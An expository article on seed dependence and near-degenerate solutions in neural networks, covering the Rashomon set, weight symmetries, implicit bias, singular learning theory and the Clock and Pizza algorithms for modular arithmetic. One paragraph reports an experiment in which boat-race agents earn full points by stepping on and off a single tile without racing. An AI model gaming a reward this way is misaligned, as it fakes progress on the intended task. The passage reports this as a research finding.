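# Near-degenerate solutions and the dependence of learned representations on the random seed

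## What does it mean for two networks to perform alike but differ inside?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. To train one, researchers give it examples with known answers, measure its errors with a formula called the loss, and use an optimization procedure to change the weights so that the loss falls. For most networks, many settings of the weights reach almost the same loss. The setting a training run ends at depends heavily on random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Two networks trained identically except for the seed can perform equally well but compute their answers in different ways. This complicates interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, because researchers often have only one trained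 network to study.

The usual optimization procedure is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves every weight a short distance against its slope. The learning rate controls how far the weights move. It is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the researcher chooses before training, like the width of the network. A run is one complete training from one seed, and its solution is the final set of weights.

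### Two weights and one equation

Two weights are enough to show the problem. Let the output for an input (x₁, x₂) be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training data hold a single example, the input (1, 1) with the right answer 2. Take half the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Any two weights that sum to 2 give zero loss, so the solutions form a line that includes (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (7, −5).

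The slope of the loss with respect to either weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both. The sum moves toward 2, while the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. From (0, 0), with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.2, 0.2) and the second to (0.36, 0.36). The error shrinks by a fifth with each step, and the weights settle at (1, 1). From (1, 0), the sum starts 1 short of 2, so each weight gains 0.5 in total and the run ends at (1.5, 0.5).

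Both solutions have zero loss, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.5. The training example fixed the sum of the weights, but the objective did not constrain their difference, so the starting point determined it.

The same thing happens in any linear regression with more weights than examples. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) explains that the gradient is always a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the weights in directions orthogonal to those inputs. It ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its start. (The point on the line nearest to (1, 0) is indeed (1.5, 0.5).) *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the part of the weights in those orthogonal directions as the component not "seen" by the data. For nonlinear networks, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove the weaker result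 that the solution lies within a constant factor of the smallest possible distance, provided that the output's sensitivity to the weights stays well behaved in a region around the start, which is not true of every network.

Weight decay breaks the tie between these solutions, but slowly. Suppose the researcher adds a small penalty of 0.001 × (w₁² + w₂²). The penalty is 0.002 at (1, 1) and 0.0025 at (1.5, 0.5), so the objective is now 0.0005 lower at (1, 1). With the same learning rate as before, the error on the training example halves about every three steps, while the difference between the weights takes about 3,500 steps to halve. Given long enough, training from any start ends very near (1, 1), but after 300 steps the starting weights still almost entirely determine which solution it has reached.

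A gap of this kind between fast fitting and slow drift can produce grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on modular ("clock") arithmetic. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), those networks got nearly every training example right early on, but took orders of magnitude more steps to climb from chance to about 100% accuracy on held-out examples. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that the whole sequence occurs in linear regression with weight decay, and that the choice of hyperparameters can lengthen the delay or remove it. The two-weight network shows a small version of this if the right answer for (1, 0) is 1. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena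 Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers had to make the initial weights much larger to produce grokking outside algorithmic data, so the phenomenon is narrower than its fame suggests. A single grokking run passes through two kinds of solution with nearly the same training loss, and only one of them works on new data.

### Near-degenerate solutions and the Rashomon set

Solutions are near-degenerate when their losses lie within a small tolerance of the lowest loss. Statisticians encountered this problem long before deep learning, and Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one event. His simplest example is a regression limited to five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Many of these choices usually come within 1% of the smallest error, and each leads to a different conclusion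 about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

Later work turned the effect into a set. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model f in a given class whose loss is within ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

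where L* is the lowest loss in the class. It matters which loss goes into the formula. The two-weight solutions tie on the training example and would not tie on a test set that contained (1, 0). A tie on held-out data is a stronger kind of likeness, and it is the kind that Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined.

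Nobody can list the full Rashomon set of a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues sampled it. They trained pools of 100 networks, varied one source of randomness at a time, and kept the networks whose held-out accuracy came within ε of the best in the pool. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, there were at least two remaining networks that disagreed on the label for as many as half of the test images. This measure is harsh because a single dissenter among up to 100 networks is enough to count an image. The size of the set is a poor guide to how much its networks disagree. On tables of measurements, varying the initial weights usually gave smaller sets than varying the data order, but the networks in those smaller sets disagreed more.

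Networks that chose the same label did not always base their choice on the same evidence. Apicella and colleagues used attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. On the tabular data, the top-scoring parts generally overlapped least when the initial weights varied. They rightly do not treat this as proof of different internal mechanisms, because different attribution methods can disagree about the same network.

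### What the seed controls and what it may not

A computer generates its "random" numbers from a fixed formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value. In training, these numbers determine the initial weights, the order of the data and, for image models, often the random crops and flips applied to the images. They also determine which units are switched off at each step under dropout, a technique that keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. One seed can control all of these, or each can have its own.

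The hardware also introduces randomness. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit, and a graphics processor (GPU) that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect on a single operation at 0.003% in one test. Setting a seed doesn't control this randomness. The GPU library they used only allowed them to turn it off, which reduced speed by about 15%.

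Training amplifies even tiny numerical errors. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both finished at about 90%. Repeating this with many different single weights produced roughly as much variability as any other source of randomness. In their larger comparison, with 100 runs per source, two networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images whether the initial weights, the data order, the image augmentation or only the GPU's rounding had varied.

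This seems to conflict with Apicella and colleagues' finding that initial weights matter most. The conflict is mostly on tabular data, where they used small fully connected networks. On images, the sources of randomness also seemed much more similar in their effects. They never ran both kinds of network on the same data, so they cannot tell whether the data or the architecture makes the difference.

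Using the same seed does not guarantee that a training run will repeat exactly. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), CPU runs matched exactly once the researchers had fixed every random choice, but the weights of GPU runs diverged within 100 steps. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used training library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds may give different results on different platforms. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from one seed.

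Engineers can remove all of this if they accept the trade-offs. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and computed each random number directly from the seed and a position. Anyone can now replay any step of their training run for a language model with 1.6 billion weights and get the same bits on different hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic GPU routines for a far larger model, with little loss of speed. Exact repetition makes a solution reproducible but no less arbitrary, because another seed would still have led to a different solution.

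Two studies might also disagree about what a network has learned for reasons other than the network's seed. They may have used different hyperparameters, or the disagreement may come from the tool used to analyze the network. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to break another network's activity into separate features. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders started from different seeds can learn different features.

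### Four levels of difference

For a given input, each unit in a network produces a number, called its activation, and the pattern of these numbers is the network's representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of units. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out some computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit in an image classifier that detects cars by combining a window feature at the top of its field of view with a wheel feature at the bottom. An algorithm is the procedure a circuit carries out, in this case looking for windows above wheels, regardless of which neurons perform it.

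With these terms, "different inside" can mean four things.

1. The same function in other coordinates. Swap two hidden units together with all their connections, and every weight comparison reports a change although no output moves for any input. Rotations of the representation can play a similar part. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from a toy transformer and a small language model, that two seeds learn the same features in the sense that some rotation lines up their directions.

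2. The same algorithm in other neurons. Here no exact relabeling turns one network into the other, but both follow the same procedure. One might keep its car detector in a single neuron while the other spreads it over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. (Olah and colleagues found both arrangements in consecutive layers of one network.)

3. A different algorithm with the same outputs on the data. A program can test whether a whole number is even by dividing it by two or by looking at its last digit, and no list of its answers will reveal which. Whether networks trained on modular addition differ in this way is a matter of dispute.

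4. Different behavior on new inputs. The two-weight solutions belong here, since they agree on the training example and part ways at (1, 0).

Two networks can use different algorithms and still behave the same, just as both tests for evenness give the right answer for every number. Comparing their raw weights doesn't show whether their algorithms differ, because the weights can also differ when the same units are in a different order.

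### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues hypothesized that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," but called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had found a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in four image architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) study the same question in language models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, and note that the strength of the similarity is still unsettled.

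A curve detector found in a single network might reflect the task of recognizing photographs, the architecture, or chance. Curve detectors also appear in networks trained from new random weights and in other architectures, which is evidence against chance and architecture, respectively, as the explanation. Biderman and colleagues complain that most circuit analysis does not make these comparisons because it studies a single model, and often a single checkpoint (a saved state) of it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes, pessimistically, that an explanation may describe its network without error and still cover only one solution in the Rashomon set, when another training run could have produced a quite different one.

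*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects studies in which networks with different initial weights, widths and architectures developed similar representations, with larger and better networks showing more similarity. However, two networks could hold similar information but use different circuits to process it. Biderman and colleagues also point out that anyone who averages over seeds has already decided to treat the seed-specific details as noise.

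How much universality matters depends on the purpose of the research. Someone auditing one deployed model needs findings that are true of that model, and these stay true whatever another seed would have produced, at least until the developer trains a replacement. Olah and colleagues accordingly thought that circuits research could survive without universality by focusing on a few important models. If the strongest form of the hypothesis held, they imagined something like a periodic table of visual features. But someone who wants to learn about the world from a network needs at least some universality. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit that affects its diagnoses may have nothing to do with the biology, so researchers should not treat it as an explanation of the disease until it has reappeared in networks trained from other seeds.

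## Why does the training objective leave so many solutions open?

The two-weight network had a line of solutions because one training example cannot determine two weights. Large networks also have many equally good solutions, partly because the data rarely determine every weight. Even unlimited data would not leave a single solution, because many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.

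### Exact symmetries

A symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. The simplest is reordering the hidden units in a layer, as in the earlier example of swapping two. A layer of n units has n! possible orders. For 10 units this is 3,628,800, and for 1,024 units it is a number with 2,640 digits.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Scaling the input to such a unit by any positive number α scales its output by α, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. Since α can vary continuously, each unit gives a continuous curve of equivalent solutions, whereas reordering units gives only separate copies.

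Transformers have more symmetries. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, catalogue them in order to line up separately trained networks before averaging their weights. The attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, show how the algebra works. Let the row vectors xᵢ and xⱼ hold the activations at two positions. A head multiplies the first by a query matrix W_Q and the second by a key matrix W_K, and the dot product of the results determines how much information moves from j to i:

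score = (xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the score. Now take any invertible matrix M, replace W_Q with W_Q M, and replace W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The product becomes

(W_Q M)(W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

and M has disappeared. If the queries and keys have 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 entries, and small changes to any of them give another version of the same head. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head moves, allow an invertible change of the same kind. A single coordinate of a query vector therefore has no fixed meaning across versions, while W_Q W_Kᵀ is the same in all of them.

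Many current language models are an exception because they use rotary position embedding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before the head compares them. M then cancels only if it commutes with those rotations, which leaves far fewer choices of M.

The whole head can also trade places with another head in its layer, and the units of the feed-forward layers can change order like those of any other network. The last symmetry in the catalogue involves the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Once the learned gains of the normalization layers have been folded into the neighboring matrices, one can rotate the entire stream, provided that every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation and every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation. (The loss is indifferent to this rotation, but an optimizer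 such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, is not.)

### One function, many representations

Reordering and rotation leave the geometry of a representation alone: two inputs with similar activations still have similar activations afterward. Other ties are less harmless. Take a network with two layers and no nonlinearity between them, so that the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. The network computes a single matrix, M = W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q of the right size,

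(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁ = M

so the function stays the same while the hidden activations change from h to Qh.

Suppose that W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hidden vectors are then also (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Inserting the Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1) changes them to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.995. A researcher comparing the hidden layers would conclude that the first network represents the two inputs as unrelated and the second represents them as near-duplicates. Yet both networks return the same outputs, because the second layer now has rows (1, −10) and (0, 10), which reverses the effect of Q.

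*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every solution of such networks and sorts them into classes. A general solution only has to fit the training data as well as possible. A least-squares solution must also keep the overall matrix W₂W₁ as small as possible (measured by the sum of its squared entries), so it ignores input directions absent from the training data. Neither condition determines how W₂W₁ is factored into the two layers, so the hidden representation can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a solution whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

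The two remaining classes are much stricter, because in both the training data determine the hidden representation except for a rotation or reflection. A minimum weight-norm solution has the smallest possible sum of squared weights over both layers. A minimum representation-norm solution minimizes the squared hidden activations on the training data plus the squared weights of the second layer. When the task was to place items in a hierarchy, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden vectors under the representation-norm condition. Under the weight-norm condition, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

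Braun and colleagues proved that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs favors these orderly representations. Noise in the inputs passes through the product W₂W₁, so its effect is the same however that product is split between the layers. Noise in the weights, however, affects each layer separately, and the solutions most robust to it are exactly those with minimum representation norm. In the 2 × 2 example, adding a little independent noise to every weight does about 50 times as much damage to the second network as to the first, because the large weights in its second layer amplify any error in the hidden activations.

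A nonlinearity between the layers blocks most choices of Q, but the representation can still change while the network's answers on the training data stay correct. Keeping those answers correct is a weaker requirement than a symmetry. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also padded ReLU networks with duplicate units and with units that have no outgoing weights, which preserves the function exactly. The padded networks were usually more sensitive to noise in the weights, in line with the linear theory, although duplicate units reduced this sensitivity somewhat by averaging out the noise.

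### What breaks a tie

Weight decay favors some of these solutions over others because it penalizes the sum of squared weights. If a ReLU unit has one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 1, changing both to 2 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the sum of squares from 17 to 8. In the linear example, the sum is 4 for the first network and about 203 for the second. But reordering and rotation do not change the sum, so weight decay does not favor any one of the versions that differ only in those ways.

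Gradient descent also favors some equally good solutions over others, even without a penalty in the objective, an effect called implicit bias. A simple example is a two-layer network with one weight in each layer, a and b, and a target of ab = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 is a solution. When the steps are very small, training conserves a² − b² because the two squares change at the same rate. From the starting point (0.1, 0), training ends near (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm. From (2, 0), it ends near (2.06, 0.49). In this example, small starting weights therefore lead to a small-norm solution, while large ones can lead to a solution with a larger norm.

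*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that gradient descent's bias toward small weights can make it miss very different solutions to the same task. The paper studies a linear recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can hold information over time. The network receives a brief pulse and must output the pulse's size after a delay. Gradient descent from small weights finds something close to the minimum-norm solution, which stores the size in a single pattern of activity that barely decays. A network can also pass the signal down a chain of activity patterns, keeping it faint during the delay and amplifying it just before the readout. This solution needs larger weights but much less activity. With N units and a delay of τ, the total activity can fall to about πτ/N, which is within a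 small factor of the theoretical minimum.

The chain would also be harder to interpret. In the networks that Qian and Pehlevan optimized for low activity, the patterns with the most activity did not have the most influence on the output. This arrangement solves the same task, but someone who studied only networks from ordinary training would probably never find it.

Noise in the units' activity also makes some otherwise equally good solutions better than others. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, analyzed a linear recurrent network that had to compute a fading average of its input. Any invertible change of coordinates gives another perfect solution when there is no noise, but noise makes the choice of coordinates matter because some directions of activity are noisier than others. Suppose two directions carry the same signal,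 with noise variances of 1 and 4. Weighting them equally in the readout gives an output variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. The best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, lower it to 0.8.

This difference affects training early. When the starting weights are small, the weights along less noisy directions grow faster, and because the growth is exponential, a slight advantage becomes decisive. The network's weights line up with the least noisy direction, so the solution depends much less on the starting point than it would without noise. However, the solution selected by noise is not necessarily a good one. If the objective also penalizes large weights, then beyond a critical noise level the best solution is to output nothing. Vastola and Rajan put that level at roughly 1/(2cκ) when the penalty is weak, where κ is the strength of the penalty and c is the rate at which the target average fades.

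### How much trained recurrent networks vary

These tie-breakers do not always lead every run to the same solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that, on several tasks, networks with identical hyperparameters found qualitatively different solutions that fell into a handful of types. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the tasks and hyperparameters to see what makes the differences between seeds larger or smaller. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 random seeds in each condition, and stopped every run on a task at about the same loss.

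They compared the networks' internal dynamics, weights and behavior. For dynamics, they measured how differently activity evolved over time, ignoring rotations. For weights, they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance. For behavior, they measured how much the error varied across networks when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

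| What increases | Internal dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | More alike | Further apart | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Further apart | Less alike |
| Width of the network | More alike | Closer together | More alike |
| Penalty for high rank or many nonzero weights | More alike | Closer together | More alike |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. More feature learning made the dynamics more consistent across networks but made behavior on longer trials less consistent. Huang, Singh and colleagues suspect that the networks were overfitting. Two networks with similar internal dynamics may therefore still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

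The result for width holds only when the amount of feature learning is fixed. In an ordinary setup, widening a network also makes it rely more on its random features, which can make the dynamics differ more between trained networks. The weight distances may also overstate how much the networks differ in function. These networks used tanh units, so flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function exactly unchanged. The comparison corrected for reordered units but not for flipped signs.

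### Solutions that training rarely reaches

Seed sweeps can only find solutions that training reaches. One way to find others is to penalize a new network during training if a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes solutions found this way on classic memory and decision tasks. The usual solutions hold information in fixed points, which are activity states that stay constant when the input stops. The new ones held it in activity that kept changing, and some performed better in difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

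Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start instead from one trained network and walk away from it. They measure how far the outputs have drifted with

D(θ) = ½ × average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ is the current one, and the average runs over a fixed set of probe inputs. The drift is zero at the start. How fast it grows in each direction depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Trained networks typically have a few steep directions and very many nearly flat ones. The method takes a small step in the flat directions, then a few steps of gradient descent on D to restore the original outputs, and repeats. When the drift gets too large, it computes the flat directions again at the new location. A researcher can let the walk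 wander or steer it toward some goal, such as making the representation as different as possible.

The first test used a recurrent network trained to store three binary values. After ordinary training, it stored the eight combinations as eight fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. An unsteered walk replaced these points with eight regions in which activity kept drifting, mostly in directions that don't affect the output. The resulting representation was about as far from the original as one trained from another seed would be. Steered walks produced representations much further from the original than those of any of ten independently trained networks, while moving the weights less. All of these networks were more than 99.9% accurate.

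The second test used a vision transformer with 22 million weights. Here the walk was designed to make the network's representation less similar to the original, as measured by CKA, a score that ignores rotation and overall scale. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the new representation was less similar to the original than the representations of seven other trained vision models, which differed in size, architecture and training objective. It was even less similar than that of an untrained network. A second similarity score, which compares each image's nearest neighbors, also fell, so the change was not just an artifact of CKA.

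The same method can preserve a reward instead of the outputs. In a simple boat-race game, an agent earned points for entering certain tiles in a clockwise direction, while its real task was to go around the track. All ten agents trained on the real task went around the track. Huang and colleagues then searched for different behavior that earned the same number of points, and three of the ten walks ended with an agent stepping on and off a single tile without making progress.

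These experiments show that other solutions exist nearby, but not that training is likely to find them. The most extreme ones came from a search that rewarded difference, and the walk preserves outputs only on the probe inputs, so behavior on other inputs needs a separate check. In image classifiers, the share of nearly flat directions grew with the network's width, so wider networks had more room for alternatives. Yet in the sweep of recurrent networks, wider networks trained from different seeds were more alike. A wider network may have more solutions available while training concentrates on a smaller share of them.

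This weakens one argument for universality in interpretability research. If many separately trained networks share a representation, the task may require it, or gradient descent may tend to find it even though others would also work. Agreement between seeds cannot distinguish these explanations, because every run uses the same optimizer.

### The Bayesian account

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes precisely how a learner could weigh fit against the number of nearby solutions. It concerns Bayesian learning, which produces a probability distribution over all settings of the weights rather than a single setting. A Bayesian learner starts with one such distribution, the prior, and multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the setting's average loss per example. Rescaling the results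 to sum to 1 gives the posterior.

The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on how well its weights fit and on how many of them fit well. The free energy F of a region combines the two. It is minus the logarithm of the region's total before rescaling, so a lower F means a higher probability. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains λ through volume: the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to 0. A small λ means that good weights are plentiful. The logarithm arises because n examples effectively rule out weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n.

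For one weight w with a loss of w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. An ordinary model with d weights and a single best setting has λ = d/2. If (1, 1) is the only input that ever occurs, the two-weight network's solutions form a line, and the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip around it with width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ rather than 1. Symmetries that let weights vary continuously without changing the loss lower λ in the same way.

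Now suppose a network has two kinds of solution. The accurate one has a loss that is lower by 0.001, and the simple one has a λ that is lower by 10. The free energy of the accurate solution minus that of the simple one is

−0.001n + 10 log n

With 10,000 examples, the accurate solution gains 10 units from its better fit and the simple solution gains about 92 from its simplicity, so nearly all of the probability is on the simple solution. The two terms balance when n = 10,000 log n, near n = 117,000. With 200,000 examples, the gains are 200 and about 122, so the accurate solution has nearly all of the probability. The change is abrupt, and the odds are close to 100 to 1 about 5,000 examples beyond the balance point. The formula omits smaller terms, and a constant difference of 10 between the two free energies would move the balance point by about 11,000 examples.

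*Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes this competition between loss and complexity as the cause of "Bayesian transitions", in which the posterior moves from one region to another as n grows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work confirmed such jumps for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the link to ordinary training conjectural. Its own experiment offers some support for the link, because an agent learning to reach a goal on a grid improved in sudden steps and its estimated λ rose at the same moments, so simple, worse policies came before complex, better ones. However, the experiment tracked these changes over training time, whereas the theory's n counts examples, and repeated passes over a fixed dataset add no new examples.

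There are other reasons the formula does not predict how a single run will end. Gradient descent follows the slope from one starting point and never compares the volumes of distant regions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) concludes that there is little a priori reason to expect such local search to favor the same solutions as the posterior, though it cites proofs that local search does so in one special family of models. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) identifies a specific way that gradient descent and posterior sampling can differ. Gradient descent without noise can stay in a poor local minimum forever, while a process that samples from the posterior always includes some noise and so escapes given unlimited time. The answer can therefore depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the time goes to infinity.

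Even if the distribution of trained solutions matched the posterior exactly, much about the solution a run reaches would still depend on the seed. All reorderings of a solution's units have the same loss and the same λ, so they are equally probable under a prior that treats the units alike, but a run ends at only one of them. In the two-weight network with the usual Gaussian prior, the posterior for the difference between the weights stays as wide as the prior however many copies of the example are added, but a single run ends at one value.

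## Do networks trained on the same arithmetic task learn the same algorithm?

To tell whether two networks follow the same algorithm, researchers have to work out what each one computes, which they have done most thoroughly for modular addition. In this task, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this works like a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

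### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer that had learned addition with p = 113. The procedure they found later became known as the Clock:

1. Place both numbers on a circle. The network's embedding, the vector it looks up for each number, turns a into the point (cos wₖa, sin wₖa), with wₖ = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the points go around the circle as a runs through its p values.
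2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos wₖ(a + b) = cos wₖa cos wₖb − sin wₖa sin wₖb and sin wₖ(a + b) = sin wₖa cos wₖb + cos wₖa sin wₖb. This requires multiplying quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which attention can do.
3. Compare the resulting point with the point for each answer c. Their dot product is the logit:

Clock logit = cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

It equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for every other answer. On the ordinary clock face, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

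When p is large, a single circle gives the right answer a logit only slightly higher than the best wrong answer's. With p = 59, the two logits are 1 and 0.994. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the logits. Answers that are neighbors on one circle are usually far apart on another, so with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 the right answer gets a total logit of 3 and the best wrong answer gets 1.94.

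Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with p = 59 and found a second procedure. The Pizza begins with the same circle, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(wₖ(a − b)/2) × (cos(wₖ(a + b)/2), sin(wₖ(a + b)/2))

The vector on the right points at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets the midpoint's distance from the center, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the center, and these lines divide the disc into slices.

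The network next has to ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on, and double its angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). (The approximation is crude. At 15° it gives 0.71 where the exact value is 0.87, and trained networks use more elaborate combinations.) Comparing the result with each answer gives

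Pizza logit ≈ |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The Pizza avoids multiplying the inputs, but its logits depend on how far apart they are. With p = 12 and k = 1, the extra factor is |cos(π(a − b)/12)|, and the right answer gets these logits:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 + 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

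On a circle of twelve numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center and all twelve logits are zero. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak logits. Circles at other frequencies compensate, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

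The same network had three more circles at twice the frequency, which help with the pairs that the first three handle badly. At double frequency, 1 and 7 both sit at 60°, so their midpoint is on the rim. It is directly opposite 240°, the position of the answer 8 on the original circle, so a negative weight produces a high logit for 8. These extra circles contributed little to the finished network, and Zhong and colleagues suspect they are left over from earlier in training.

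### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues mainly compared two one-layer transformers, one with standard attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are, so it can only add them.

Their first measure, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In a Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are identical, whereas in a Clock the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 99.4% in the constant-attention network and 33.4% in the standard one.

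The second measure, distance irrelevance, is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. If the logit depends only on a − b, the result is 0. The constant-attention network scored 0.17, and the standard one scored 0.85.

They also fitted both logit formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weak evidence for the Clock formula, because the two formulas share a cosine, and the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly.

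### What architecture decides and what the seed decides

These two networks differed in architecture, so comparing them does not show the effect of the seed. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention was a weighted average of constant and standard attention. At a width of 128, the learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of standard attention increased. In wider networks, the change occurred at a higher share. They attribute this to width benefiting the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number however long the vectors are.

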